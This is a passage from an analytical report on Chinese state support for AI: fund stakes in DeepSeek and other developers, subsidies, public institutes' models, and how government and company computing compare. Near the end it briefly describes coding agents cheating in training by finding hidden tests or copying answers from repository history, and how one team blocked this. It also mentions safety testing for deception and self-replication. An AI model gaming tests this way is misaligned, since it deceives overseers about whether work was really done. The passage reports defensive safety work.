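The China Internet Investment Fund, which China's internet regulator and finance ministry set up, has invested more widely. 战投观察 counts at least 36 AI companies among its 100 investments, including 13 that make or support AI chips and six model developers. China Mobile's fund has made 58 investments, about 43 of them in AI, quantum technology and robotics. These investments often lead to collaboration. When the fund bought into one quantum computing supplier, for example, China Mobile's cloud business went from buying the supplier's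 products to developing technology with it.

### The AI fund's stakes in model developers

The National AI Industry Investment Fund has never published a list of its investments. In October 2026 an MIIT official said only that it had backed "a batch of" good projects. 战投观察 found about 16 investments in company records and news reports, including stakes in the listed speech technology company iFlytek and the robot maker Deep Robotics. Three of the companies are prominent model developers:

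| Company | Amount from the AI fund | Stake | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kling | 1.4 billion yuan | About 1.14% | Stock exchange filing by its parent, Kuaishou |
| DeepSeek, first round | About 980 million yuan | About 0.28% at the time | Company registry for the stake; news reports for the amount |
| DeepSeek, second round | About 1 billion yuan | Probably about 0.16% more | News reports for the amount; stake inferred from the registry |
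| Moonshot AI | Not published | Not published | 战投观察's list |

The best documented case is Kling, an AI video business that the short-video company Kuaishou turned into a separate company. The AI fund invested 1.4 billion yuan at a price that implies Kling was worth about 123 billion yuan. The fund also received redemption rights, according to TechNode's *Kuaishou’s Kling AI brings in China AI fund with RMB1.4 billion investment* (2026). These rights generally let an investor ask for its money back if certain events occur, such as the company failing to go public by an agreed date. They reduce the state's risk, but are worth little if the company has run out of money. Kling's models are specialized for video, so the investment does not fund a general-purpose frontier model.

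Moonshot, which develops the Kimi family of general-purpose models, would fit that description better. The blog 战投观察 reports in a list that the AI fund led its funding round of more than $3.5 billion. A lead investor usually negotiates the terms and contributes a large share, but the total doesn't show how much the AI fund paid. The blog's list is weaker evidence than the filings for Kling and DeepSeek.

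The fund's visible spending on the same list comes to about 5.4 billion yuan in 21 months, or 9 percent of its capital. That figure probably leaves out Moonshot, for which the list gives no separate amount, so the true total could be several billion yuan higher. The fund also has a 13-year life, so it isn't obviously behind schedule.

### What 0.28 percent of DeepSeek buys

DeepSeek refused outside investors for years while the hedge fund of its founder, Liang Wenfeng, paid for its research. It began accepting them in 2026 to pay for computing power and better employee benefits, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese filing implies DeepSeek valuation of around $67b* (2026). The first round, in June, raised about 51 billion yuan. Liang led it himself with about 20 billion yuan, despite speculation that the Big Fund would lead it, according to Jiang's *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s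 grip amid heated AI rivalry* (2026).

DeepSeek hasn't announced a valuation for the round. The best evidence is a stock exchange filing by Anhui Korrun, a luggage maker that had invested in one of the participating funds. According to the filing, the fund paid 2.9 billion yuan for 0.8265 percent of DeepSeek, which implies a valuation of about 351 billion yuan. Other estimates ranged from 320 billion to 400 billion.

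At a value of 350 billion yuan, the AI fund's stake works out as follows:

980 million ÷ 350 billion = 0.0028, or 0.28 percent

The registry shows the same percentage, according to 东方财富网's *DeepSeek首轮融资落地 腾讯、宁德时代、国家人工智能产业基金悉数入股* (2026). If DeepSeek paid out a billion yuan in profits, the fund would receive about 2.8 million. The fund also gains if the company becomes more valuable. DeepSeek issued new shares in the October round, which reduced the fund's original stake to about 0.23 percent, but the round reportedly valued the company at 615.5 billion yuan. At that valuation, the stake was worth about 1.4 billion yuan on paper, up from the 980 million the fund had invested a few months earlier.

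The AI fund bought its shares in DeepSeek directly, as 郑 (2026) reports in *DeepSeek第二轮融资落地！31家出资方都是谁？*. The other outside investors had to put their money into a partnership that Liang manages and that gives them no votes in the company. Under Chinese company law, shareholders in a private company vote in proportion to their capital unless the company's articles provide otherwise. They can also read the minutes of shareholder meetings and the financial reports, and ask to inspect the accounts. This access to information may matter more to a government than the vote.

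A stake of 0.28 percent is far too small for control. Shareholders generally need 10 percent of the votes to call a special meeting and two-thirds to change the company's articles, raise capital or approve a merger. IT之家's *DeepSeek新一轮千亿级融资落地，梁文锋保留绝对控制权* (2026) estimates that Liang still owned about 67.4 percent, directly and indirectly, after the second round, which is just above two-thirds. His company also manages the investors' partnerships and so votes their shares.

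The AI fund therefore can't use its shares to choose what DeepSeek trains, force it to release or withhold a model, or replace Liang. The government might still be able to influence some of these decisions through regulation. The fund's money also gave it little leverage in June, since it made up about 2 percent of the round and DeepSeek could easily have raised that amount elsewhere.

### The October round

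DeepSeek raised 105.5 billion yuan ($15.8 billion) in its second round, more than double its original target of 50 billion, The Information's *Behind DeepSeek’s $16 Billion Funding* reported on October 30. State investors contributed about 27 percent, compared with 2 percent in June, according to 智东西's summary of the report (2026). DeepSeek has not confirmed the amount, but several investors had already told 证券时报 that it had raised about 100 billion yuan (*确认！多家A股公司参与DeepSeek新一轮千亿级融资*, 2026).

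In November the company registry listed 31 new partners in a second partnership, which owns 17.265 percent of DeepSeek. The registry gives each partner's share but not how much it paid. The payments can be estimated from the reported 10 billion yuan that Tencent, the owner of WeChat, paid for 9.5653 percent of the partnership. The shares below come from the registry data in 杨 (2026), in *DeepSeek，千亿融资落地*:

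| State-linked investor | Share of the partnership | Estimated payment | Indirect stake in DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|
| China Mobile | 7.65% | 8.0 billion yuan | 1.32% |
| CITIC Securities | 7.65% | 8.0 billion yuan | 1.32% |
| China Life, through a related fund | 4.78% | 5.0 billion yuan | 0.83% |
| China Telecom | 2.87% | 3.0 billion yuan | 0.50% |
| CICC, through two investment vehicles | 1.91% | 2.0 billion yuan | 0.33% |
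| SMIC, through a related fund | 1.60% | 1.7 billion yuan | 0.28% |
| Total | 26.47% | 27.7 billion yuan | 4.57% |

The AI fund's second investment of about 1 billion yuan brings the total to roughly 28.7 billion, or 27 percent of the round, which is close to The Information's figure. This suggests that the reported state share included SMIC's related fund, because the total would be under 26 percent without it.

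The AI fund is not among the 31 partners and probably bought shares directly again. DeepSeek's registered capital rose by 3,471,211 yuan, of which the partnership took 3,438,974, according to 智东西's *千亿融资落地！梁文锋隔离个人份额，31家机构入局DeepSeek* (2026). The remaining 32,237 yuan is about 0.16 percent of DeepSeek's capital. At the round's reported valuation, that stake would cost almost exactly 1 billion yuan. If the AI fund bought it, the fund now owns about 0.4 percent of the company, and the state-linked investors together own about 5 percent. Some state banks also hold small indirect stakes through an environmental investment fund, according to 证券时报's *DeepSeek完成首轮融资 多家A股公司间接参股* (2026).

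The 27 percent is the state investors' share of the money in one round, and that whole round bought less than a fifth of the company. Their share of the votes is even smaller, perhaps 0.4 percent, because all six investors in the table had to accept the voteless partnership. Liang owns 99 percent of the firm that manages the partnership. That firm makes the partnership's decisions, although it holds only 0.0001 percent of the capital.

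杨 reports that DeepSeek gave investors little information and almost no room to negotiate. One state investor stayed out because its rules did not allow it to join the deal's structure. The AI fund bought shares directly, possibly because it had a similar rule.

It is also unclear how far the investors were acting for the government. China Mobile and China Telecom sell cloud computing and could gain a large customer. CITIC Securities is reportedly preparing DeepSeek's stock market listing in Shanghai, so it has a commercial reason to own shares. China Life has to invest its customers' premiums. The state controls all four companies and could have encouraged them to invest, but a private telecom company, broker or insurer could have invested for the same reasons.

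The October investment is large enough to matter even without control of DeepSeek. About $4.3 billion is more than half of what the hardware in xAI's Colossus was worth in March 2025, and DeepSeek raised the money mainly to develop general-purpose models and buy computing power for them. The AI fund's June investment was too small to make much difference to DeepSeek's training budget, but the combined October investment was large enough to do so. The October investment is an ownership stake, the fourth of the five forms on the scale of state support. It counts as direct sponsorship to the extent that DeepSeek's models are at the frontier.

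### Vouchers, cheap power and research grants

Chinese governments also subsidize AI companies without taking shares. With a compute voucher, a company rents computing power from an approved provider and the city pays part of the bill. In March 2024 the Financial Times reported that at least 17 city governments had promised vouchers, typically worth $140,000 to $280,000. Shanghai announced a larger program in July 2025, with 600 million yuan for computing and 400 million yuan for using models and buying training data.

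Shenzhen offers up to 500 million yuan of "training vouchers" a year. They cover up to half the cost of renting computing power to train a large model, or 60 percent for a start-up, with a limit of 10 million yuan (about $1.4 million). The vouchers can make a big difference to a small developer, but even the maximum would cover very little of a frontier training run.

Vouchers also help the data centers, and this may be their more important effect in cities with idle machines. If a voucher is valid only at local centers, the developer gets cheaper computing and the city's own center gets a customer. If the developer would have rented the same machines anyway, it pays less, but the city's spending produces no additional AI research.

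Some local power discounts favor Chinese chips. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia had cut electricity bills by up to half for large data centers that used domestic chips. Centers with foreign chips did not qualify. Companies including Alibaba and ByteDance had complained about higher power costs, because Chinese chips needed about 30 to 50 percent more electricity than Nvidia's H20 for the same output.

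If a Chinese system uses 40 percent more electricity than an Nvidia system but its operator pays half price, its power bill is 1.4 × 0.5 = 0.7 times that of the Nvidia system. A 29 percent discount would be enough to break even. The remaining savings can help pay for rewriting software or for a higher chip price. As Chinese chips become more efficient, the same discount will become a larger net subsidy unless the provinces reduce it.

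Research grants pay for specific technical work, such as the 22 computing technologies in MIIT's 2025 call. Other ministries and local governments have their own programs. Grants suit early research that might help the whole industry but earn no profit for the team that does it, such as software for systems that mix different chips. A fund can recover its money if the company succeeds, but the government does not get back what it spends on vouchers, discounts and most grants, and this spending gives it no vote and no share of the profits.

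### Did private capital leave, or did the state push it out?

By June 2024 China had more than 2,000 government funds managing about 4.5 trillion yuan. He Jie, a government adviser quoted in *2025年国办1号文聚焦政府投资基金 擘画行业高质量发展蓝图* (杨, 2025), complained that they invested heavily in the same fields and attracted too little other capital. Local governments have good reasons to choose AI and chips when Beijing promotes both. But supporting a weak chip company in each of 20 cities may achieve less than giving the same money to the best two or three companies.

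The opposite risk is that a city bets too much on one company. Hefei, the capital of Anhui province, helped to create the memory chipmaker CXMT, which has now invested in DeepSeek. Supporters often cite Hefei as a model for other cities, but a Shanghai fund manager quoted in AVCJ's *China guidance funds* compared its approach to gambling and described the alternative as "sprinkling". In Wuhan, local officials supported Hongxin, a chip factory project that collapsed without producing chips. Judging the Hefei approach only by CXMT would leave out failures like Hongxin.

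Caution can also waste money. State fund managers face strict supervision of public assets, so a loss may hurt their careers more than a big gain helps them. President Xi Jinping has told investors to "invest early, invest small", but most of the AI fund's best-known investments don't fit that advice. DeepSeek, Moonshot and Kling were all worth billions of dollars before the fund invested, and iFlytek was already a listed company. These choices are understandable for a fund that wants to support national leaders, but they do little for unknown teams with no revenue, where a public investor could make more difference.

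The strongest argument for state funds is that few others were willing to invest. *How Beijing became China’s biggest tech venture capitalist, from AI to chips* (Chen, 2026) reports that state-linked investors supplied more than 90 percent of the committed private equity capital that one data company tracked in 2025, up from just under 79 percent in 2021. Western investors and wealthy Chinese had pulled back. US rules have also barred American investors from many Chinese chip and AI deals since January 2025.

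Estimates of the state's share vary widely, probably because they define state investors differently. Some include any investor in which the state owns a stake, while a narrower count might include only those it controls. In KrASIA's *Beneath the bureaucracy*, the financier Ji Xing put the share at 41 percent in 2023, up from 20 percent in 2014.

A rising state share also doesn't show that the state is crowding out private investors. If the state cuts its investment from 79 yuan to 72 and private investors cut theirs from 21 to 8, the state's share rises from 79 to 90 percent even though it is investing less. Crowding out would mean that private investors wanted to invest but state funds had taken the best deals, driven up prices or attached conditions that made the deals unattractive. The State Council's 2025 guidelines tell funds to avoid displacing other capital, according to Xinhua's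 *China to promote high-quality development of government investment funds* (2025). Caixin's *Venture Capital in China Flounders as State Takes Over* (2025) found that many people in the industry blamed the funds for distorting investment but expected them to stay.

The case for state money is fairly strong for chip factories, which need huge sums for many years, and for start-ups that lost access to American investors, but it is much weaker for DeepSeek. Private investors supplied nearly three-quarters of the October round, and 杨 reports that demand for shares still exceeded supply. DeepSeek could turn investors away and preferred those that could help its business. China Mobile and China Telecom may have appealed to it because they have data centers and millions of business customers as well as money.

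## What do China's public research institutes build?

China's public research institutes mainly build AI models for science, and tests and software that other developers can use. Their newest models are far ahead of company models on some specialized scientific tasks, but trail the best private Chinese models on most tasks that require an agent. Several of these models started from ones that Alibaba had already trained, so the state paid for only part of their development.

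### The main institutes

| Institute | Founded | Main public backers | Main AI work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese Academy of Sciences | 1949 | Central government | ScienceOne scientific models |
| Peng Cheng Laboratory, Shenzhen | 2018 | Shenzhen and Guangdong governments | Models trained on Huawei chips, computing network |
| Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) | 2018 | Science ministry and Beijing government | WuDao and Emu models, software for Chinese chips |
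| Shanghai AI Laboratory | 2020 | Shanghai government | Intern models, tests, software tools |
| Zhongguancun Academy, Beijing | 2024 | Beijing government | Doctoral training and AI for science |

The Chinese Academy of Sciences answers directly to the State Council and has about 100 institutes. Its Institute of Automation leads work on ScienceOne. Chinese officials call the other four "new-type research institutions". They depend heavily on public money but have more freedom than traditional state institutes over hiring, pay and cooperation with companies. BAAI's founding members, for example, included Baidu, Xiaomi and ByteDance as well as Peking University and Tsinghua University.

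Public funding lets the institutes work on problems with few paying customers, such as interpreting earthquake signals. It also means they need to keep officials interested, which may be one reason so many of them now work on AI for science.

### Shanghai's Intern models

Shanghai AI Laboratory released its first Intern language model in 2023 and a scientific version, Intern-S1, in July 2025. *Intern-S1* (2025) describes a model with 241 billion parameters, most of which came from Alibaba's Qwen3-235B. The laboratory added components for images and for measurements over time, such as seismic waves. It then trained the model on another 5 trillion tokens, about half of them from scientific sources. Only about 2 percent of the text collected from the web for the chosen fields was relevant, and filtering raised this to over 50 percent.

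Alibaba had already trained Qwen3 on about 36 trillion tokens, roughly seven-eighths of the combined training. It released its own upgrade of Qwen3-235B in the same month as Intern-S1. Alibaba reported that the upgrade scored 92.3 on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, while Intern-S1 scored 86.0.

Intern-S1-Pro followed on February 4, 2026, with a trillion parameters. It is a mixture-of-experts model, which divides much of its network into parts called experts and uses only a few at a time. According to Shanghai Observer's *Shanghai AI Lab open-sources trillion-parameter science AI model* (2026), it has 512 experts and uses eight at once, or about 22 billion parameters. The laboratory made the larger model by copying experts from Intern-S1 and training it on 6 trillion more tokens, during which the copies diverged.

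A common rule of thumb gives the amount of calculation this took:

6 × 22 billion active parameters × 6 trillion tokens ≈ 8 × 10²³ calculations

A thousand GPUs, each sustaining 400 trillion calculations a second, would need about 23 days for the training run, which would cost roughly $1.1 million at $2 per GPU-hour. The estimate leaves out salaries, failed experiments and post-training, and a less efficient system would take longer. Even so, it shows how an institute can produce a trillion-parameter model on a modest budget if it starts from an existing model.

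The newest generation, Intern-S2-Preview, came out in August 2026. InternLM's *Intern-S2-Preview*, the page for a version with 35 billion parameters, describes that model as "continued pretrained from Qwen3.5". The main version has 397 billion parameters, the same number as Alibaba's Qwen3.5-397B, so it very probably started from that model.

A state-backed laboratory that trains its own models comes close to the fifth form of state support, which is running frontier training. It qualifies if those models are at the frontier.

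### How the Intern models compare with private ones

*Intern-S1-Pro* (2026) compares that model with Kimi K2.5, which Moonshot had released days earlier. Bai, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Intern-S2-Preview*, tested the August model against several company models, of which GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Zhipu was the strongest Chinese one on most agent tasks. Higher scores are better:

| Test | Subject | Intern-S1-Pro | Kimi K2.5 | Intern-S2-Preview | GLM-5.2 |
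|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | General knowledge | 86.6 | 87.1 | 89.8 | 87.2 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | Programming problems | 74.3 | 85.0 | – | – |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Long software tasks | – | – | 61.6 | 62.1 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Work on a command line | – | – | 67.4 | 77.9 |
| ResearchClawBench | Research from raw data to report | – | – | 18.4 | 23.4 |
| SciReasoner | 149 scientific tasks | 55.5 | 15.3 | 64.0 | 51.5 |
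| Biology-Instructions | DNA, RNA and proteins | 52.5 | 10.7 | 56.9 | 6.3 |

The Intern models have become competitive on general knowledge, and Intern-S2-Preview almost matched GLM-5.2 on long software tasks. But it was well behind GLM-5.2 on command-line tasks, and even further behind Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, which scored 84.6 on them. These results make it hard to call Intern-S2-Preview a frontier model, though it is much closer to the frontier than a narrow scientific model would be.

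The huge leads in biology are less impressive than they look because Shanghai AI Laboratory trained Intern-S1-Pro on the Biology-Instructions dataset's training examples. The company models probably had much less practice with the tasks and their unusual answer formats. Similarly, Intern-S2-Preview scored 67.9 against 1.5 for GLM-5.2 on MP20, a test of predicting crystal structures that comes with 27,136 training examples. But on a test of mostly expert questions about scientific images, Kimi K2.5 scored a point higher than Intern-S1-Pro.

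The lead on SciReasoner also shrank from 40 points in the first paper to about 12 in the second. One possible reason is that company models improved quickly at science. Another is that the team ran the first paper's test with extended reasoning turned off, which could have held the general models back.

A fairer comparison is between Intern-S1-Pro and a small specialist model trained on the same biology data. Intern-S1-Pro scored higher on 17 of 21 tasks and averaged 52.5 to the specialist's 39.2, although it did much worse at classifying some types of RNA. This supports the laboratory's view that a large general model can learn a specialty better than a small specialist model can. But the laboratory had also improved the data, so size may not explain the whole difference.

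The laboratory has since tested a cheaper way to add a specialty. It leaves the 397-billion-parameter model unchanged and runs a second model, with 4 billion parameters, beside it. Each predicts the next token, and a small router mixes the two predictions:

final prediction = (1 − λ) × main model + λ × specialist

The router can set λ close to 1 for a question about proteins and close to 0 for ordinary conversation. With a biology specialist attached, the average score on Biology-Instructions rose from 56.9 to 60.3, and results in other fields changed little. A research group could train a specialist like this without the hardware needed to retrain the main model.

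### Which chips trained them?

Shanghai AI Laboratory presents Intern-S1-Pro as a success for Chinese computing. According to *Towards AI4S 2.0*, the release announcement, the lab's researchers worked with Huawei's Ascend team from the initial design stage and adapted everything from basic operations to the training software. They also worked with the Chinese chipmaker Muxi.

This doesn't show that the laboratory trained the whole model on Chinese chips. Its papers describe calculations with 8-bit floating-point numbers, which Huawei's main Ascend chips in 2025 did not support in hardware. The Intern-S1 paper also lists software written for Nvidia's Hopper GPUs. The laboratory therefore almost certainly trained Intern-S1 on Nvidia chips and probably used them for at least some of the work on Intern-S1-Pro. Adapting a finished model to run on Ascend chips is useful, but easier than completing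 a long training run on them.

Peng Cheng Laboratory has a clearer record of training on Huawei chips. In April 2021 it and Huawei presented PanGu-α, a language model with 200 billion parameters trained on 2,048 Ascend 910 chips. PLUG, the largest Chinese-language model Alibaba announced that month, had 27 billion. BAAI followed in June with WuDao 2.0, which had 1.75 trillion. Public institutes were then among the leaders in China, at least by model size.

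Peng Cheng trained another 200-billion-parameter model, Peng Cheng Mind, in 2023. The lab's main Ascend cluster had 4,096 chips, less than half the 10,000 that CAICT considers necessary for a large base model. But the number of chips wasn't the only limit. DeepSeek trained its much stronger V3 model in 2024 on 2,048 Nvidia H800s, each with roughly four times the rated speed of an Ascend 910, and used very efficient algorithms.

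BAAI has since put more effort into models that combine text with images and video. Its Emu3 model, released in September 2024, has only 8 billion parameters and uses next-token prediction for all three. BAAI did not build it to match the abilities of the largest company models.

### The Academy's ScienceOne

The Chinese Academy of Sciences launched ScienceOne in July 2025 and expanded it on April 28, 2026, into ScienceOne 100, which has a general scientific model, eight models for particular disciplines and more than 100 smaller applications. The team trained the new general model on 6.5 million records from the Academy's library, network center and other units, according to *“磐石100”模型体系发布 为科学研究提供智能支撑* (帅 and 褚, 2026). By the time of the expansion, more than 50 of the Academy's research units were using the system.

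The next version, ScienceOne Omni 2.0, followed on July 17. *S1-Omni* (2026) describes a model that handles molecules, proteins, crystals, spectra and images together. A shared model with 32 billion parameters reads the request and selects one of several output components. One component predicts numbers, for example, and another produces a protein's three-dimensional structure, so the model doesn't have to write out thousands of coordinates as text.

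The team reports that the model beat GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on 16 of 18 tests of how a drug behaves in the body. Both of those are American models, so the results don't show how it compares with GLM-5.2 or other private Chinese models of that summer. A model this specialized would probably do worse than those Chinese models at general work. Its shared part is a version of S1-VL-32B, which *S1-VL* (2026) traces back to Alibaba's Qwen3-VL-32B.

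The strongest evidence for ScienceOne comes from research results rather than tests of the model. 李 reports in *中国科学院发布“磐石100”模型体系,让AI成为科学家“最强搭档”* that an agent called Dr. Sai found more than 11 new ways for particles to decay, using data from the Beijing Spectrometer. Another model suggested three new drug targets within 30 days, and experiments confirmed them. People also do such work, however, and the Academy's account does not compare ScienceOne's results with those of a team working without it.

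The Academy reports that its solar flare model caught 100 percent of the strongest flares and had a "true skill statistic" of 0.95. This statistic is the share of flares caught minus the share of quiet periods with false alarms. If both numbers refer to the same flares, the model raised a false alarm in 5 percent of quiet periods. If a strong flare occurred on 10 days out of 1,000, the model would catch all 10 but also raise about 50 false alarms. That could still be very useful to a satellite operator who can switch equipment to a safe mode cheaply, but less useful to someone who must spend a lot of money responding to each alarm.

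*China rolls out AI system to speed scientific research* (Li, 2026) reports that the system's most popular function was an assistant for reading scientific papers, according to Zeng Dajun, a deputy director of the Institute of Automation. The Academy puts the assistant's accuracy at 90 percent, compared with about 70 percent for leading foreign systems. If these figures are right, the assistant makes about a third as many errors as those systems but still gets one answer in ten wrong.

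### The supercomputing research agent

The State Council's "AI+" initiative of August 2025 called for using AI to speed up scientific discovery, and the five-year plan for 2026 to 2030 repeats the goal. Many organizations have built their own tools in response. For instance, the Shanghai Academy of AI for Science launched a research agent called Dasheng in March 2026 on a platform it had built with Fudan University and a local company, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *SAIS builds AI-for-science ecosystem in Shanghai* (2026).

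The best-known example is a scientific-computing agent that opened on the National Supercomputing Internet on December 23, 2025. A researcher describes a task in ordinary language, and the agent divides it into steps, reserves computing power, runs the simulation software, analyzes the output and writes a report. The Chinese Academy of Sciences' *China Launches Scientific-Computing Agent for Supercomputing Network* (2025) reports that tasks that once took a full day now take about an hour. At launch, the agent supported nearly 100 common tasks in fields such as materials science and biotechnology.

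A materials scientist could use the agent to find out how a new alloy behaves at high temperatures. Without it, she would have to choose a program, prepare its input files, find a suitable computer, wait for the job and convert the output into graphs. The agent can do these steps for her, which matters most for researchers who know their subject but have never used a supercomputer. China Daily (2025) reported that Qian Depei, who heads the network's expert panel, also emphasized easier access.

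The network serves more than a thousand government agencies, companies, universities and research institutions, according to The Star's *China launches super-powered AI science system* (2026). These are potential users of the agent, so the number doesn't show how many have tried it. In July 2026 the network started a six-month program for outside developers to contribute agents, models and tools (Yicai Global, 2026). Its cluster in Zhengzhou is China's largest facility specifically for AI in science, according to China Daily's *China launches largest AI4S computing cluster with 60,000 chips* (2026).

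The Star presented the agent as China's answer to the Genesis Mission and noted that China had deployed it while the American program still had months left to demonstrate a working capability. The two projects are similar in that both let an agent plan a study, run simulations on public supercomputers and evaluate the results, and both aim to give scientists a single point of access to computers at different sites.

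The main difference is that none of the supercomputing agent's published functions includes a physical experiment, though it can simulate a hundred alloys and recommend one. The American design includes physical experiments in its loop, but DOE had demonstrated only parts of that loop by November 2026. China launched earlier but with a simpler service, so its launch is not evidence that it was ahead in automated experiments.

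The programs also differ in who can use them and what data they use. Businesses can join the Chinese network, which is a rental service, while DOE chooses research teams and links its platform to the laboratories' own data, some of it classified. The Star warned that an agent with access to secret data could expose information about citizens or weapons, but it did not report that the Chinese agent has such access.

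ScienceOne is closer to the American loop because the Academy also runs large instruments. Zhang Jiajun, a researcher at the Institute of Automation, told 李 that the aim was for AI to handle the whole cycle of collecting data, forming hypotheses, checking them and trying again. So far the Academy has automated individual parts. IHEP's *AI Technology Leads New Paradigm in Scientific Research at Large-scale Facilities* (2026) reports that in January 2026 scientists at the China Spallation Neutron Source, which studies materials with beams of neutrons, held a training session on a new agent for analyzing its data. Using that analysis to choose the next sample would bring the facility much closer to a closed loop.

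### Open models, tests and safety research

The institutes give away much of what they make. Shanghai AI Laboratory allows free commercial use of its models. By February 2026, users had downloaded Intern-S1 more than 410,000 times, and nearly 200 institutions had asked to work with the laboratory. Downloads of the largest models can be much lower. InternLM's download page for *Intern-S2-Preview-397B* showed 404 downloads in a month. That page covers only one website, and many people may use the model online instead of downloading it, because its parameters take up almost 800 gigabytes at 16 bits each.

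The institutes share less of their training data. The ScienceOne team published the parameters and code of its Omni model but only 10,000 of its more than 8 million training records, or about 0.1 percent. Outsiders can use and adapt the model but couldn't reproduce it from that sample.

The laboratory's tools may have more influence than its models. MinerU turns scientific PDFs, including their tables and equations, into text that a model can learn from. XTuner trains models and OpenCompass tests them. Any developer can use these tools, including companies that don't use the Intern models.

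Shanghai AI Laboratory also led the work on SGI-Bench, a set of 1,263 problems that cover the research process from reading papers to interpreting experiments. *Probing Scientific General Intelligence of LLMs with Scientist-Aligned Workflows* (2025) introduced the test, with authors from universities and the Chinese Academy of Sciences. The laboratory's own model, Intern-S2-Preview, scored 49.4, below GLM-5.2 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 Code, so the test was probably not designed to favor it.

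In July 2025, Shanghai AI Laboratory and the consultancy Concordia AI published a framework for managing frontier AI risks. In an accompanying study, the laboratory tested models for dangers such as deception, self-replication and helping with cyberattacks, and found none that crossed its "red lines". Private developers have less reason to publish such results about competing models. BAAI co-hosted a meeting of Chinese and foreign scientists on AI safety in Beijing in March 2024.

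Some of the laboratory's ordinary engineering is also relevant to safety. A coding agent can cheat in training by finding the hidden tests or copying the correct answer from a project's history. The Intern-S2-Preview team kept the tests out of the agent's workspace, deleted the history and restored the original test files before grading. These steps make it harder for a model to learn that cheating works, but they cover only the methods the team anticipated.

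### Software for Chinese chips

Public institutes are well placed to write software for Chinese chips, since a private developer that can get Nvidia GPUs has little reason to spend months supporting Huawei's chips. BAAI's FlagOS lets developers run the same model on chips from different manufacturers and, if it works well, handles most of the adaptation for them.

Shanghai AI Laboratory's work on mixture-of-experts models could also help. When a model can select any eight experts, several may be on the same chip, which then delays the others and can run out of memory. The laboratory divided the experts into eight groups, one per chip, and had the model select one expert from each group, so that every chip runs the same number. This let the laboratory make Intern-S1-Pro four times as large as Intern-S1 with only about a 20 percent loss in training efficiency. The method doesn't depend on the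 brand of chip, so it should also suit Ascend clusters.

It is hard to tell how much this software has helped Chinese chipmakers, because Huawei and its customers also write their own. A company could test this by training a leading model on Chinese chips with an institute's software and reporting how much time the software saved.

### People who move between institutes and companies

BAAI's most important contribution to frontier models may have been the people who worked on WuDao. Tang Jie, who led the project, co-founded Zhipu, and Yang Zhilin, who worked on it, founded Moonshot in 2023. Their companies developed GLM-5.2 and Kimi K2.5, the two models that outperformed Shanghai's models on several of the tests above.

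BAAI deserves only part of the credit for the two companies. Tang was a professor at Tsinghua, where Yang had been his student, and Zhipu already existed when the WuDao project began. But WuDao gave its researchers early experience with very large models and the money to train them, which few Chinese companies offered in 2020. These two cases don't show how many researchers have left public institutes overall.

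People also move from companies to the institutes. Zhou Bowen, the director of Shanghai AI Laboratory, previously led AI research at the online retailer JD.com. Liu Tieyan, who heads Zhongguancun Academy, came from Microsoft's research laboratory. Both had experience running large research teams.

Many researchers at public institutes can work with companies without leaving their jobs. *S1-NexusAgent* (Pang, Ren and colleagues, 2026), a paper on an agent for ScienceOne, lists 31 authors, six of whom work for Zidong Taichu, a company that grew out of the Institute of Automation. *Bohrium + SciMaster* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) has an author who belongs to both Zhongguancun Academy and DP Technology, a private company that sells software for scientific research. In such teams, a company can learn from publicly funded work without hiring researchers away from the institute.

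## How does government computing compare with that of the leading AI companies?

Neither government has a computer nearly as powerful as the largest ones AI companies use. The biggest company data center has about 25 times the computing power of El Capitan, the US nuclear weapons supercomputer, and about 14 times that of a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia that is among the largest in China. Headline figures often suggest otherwise because governments and chipmakers quote speeds at different numerical precisions. Neither government could train a current frontier model in a reasonable time on the machines it owns today, but the US government probably could on Solstice, its largest planned computer.

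### One number, two precisions

In October 2025 NVIDIA (2025) announced that two new machines at Argonne National Laboratory, Solstice and Equinox, would deliver a combined 2,200 exaflops of "AI performance". That would nominally match China's official national total for June 2026, which was 2,185 exaflops.

Xinhua specified that the Chinese figure is at 16-bit precision. Nvidia's announcement gave no precision, but the speed per chip is a clue: 2,200 exaflops divided among 110,000 Blackwell chips is 20 petaflops each (a petaflops is a thousandth of an exaflops). HotHardware's *NVIDIA And Oracle Collaborate On Beastly 100K Blackwell GPU AI Supercomputer* concluded that the figure was almost certainly for 4-bit or 8-bit calculations.

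That doesn't fully explain the difference. Figures that Tom's Hardware gave for Nvidia's next chip, Rubin, imply that a Blackwell reaches about 10 petaflops at 4 bits. The remaining factor of two probably comes from sparsity. Nvidia's chips can skip half of the calculations if half of a model's parameters are zeros in a suitable pattern. The company often advertises the doubled speed, although many models don't have that pattern.

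At 16 bits a Blackwell chip manages about 2.5 petaflops, so the two machines would have:

110,000 chips × 2.5 petaflops = 275 exaflops

This is about an eighth of China's total. The conversion doesn't work in the other direction, because many older chips in China have no hardware for 4-bit calculations and so wouldn't run eight times faster with them.

The plan for Solstice has since changed. In May 2026 Ian Buck, a vice president at Nvidia, said that it would use 100,000 Rubin chips and reach 5,000 exaflops, according to NVIDIA's *Powering the Next American Century*. Buck called this five times the entire TOP500 list of supercomputers combined. But the TOP500 measures speed at 64 bits, and the advertised speed for Solstice is at 4. The chip specifications that Wccftech published show how much this matters:

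| Precision | Speed of one Rubin chip | Speed of Solstice |
|---|---|---|
| 4 bits | 50 petaflops | 5,000 exaflops |
| 16 bits | 4 petaflops | 400 exaflops |
| 64 bits | 0.033 petaflops | 3.3 exaflops |

At 64 bits, Solstice would have about twice El Capitan's measured speed, far less than five times the combined speed of the whole list. Solstice and Equinox together would have about 425 exaflops at 16 bits, a fifth of China's June total.

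Chinese companies advertise the same way. Shilov (2026) reported in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* that a Huawei cluster of 15,488 chips scales to 120 exaflops. That is 7.7 petaflops per chip, almost four times what Huawei's 2026 flagship can do even at 4 bits, so the figure must describe a newer chip, very probably at low precision.

Measuring every system at 16-bit precision makes the comparisons fairer but understates the speed of the newest hardware. Rubin is only 1.6 times as fast as Blackwell at 16 bits, but five times as fast at running models with 4-bit numbers. A laboratory that mainly runs trained models would gain much more from Solstice than the 16-bit figure suggests.

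### The largest sites

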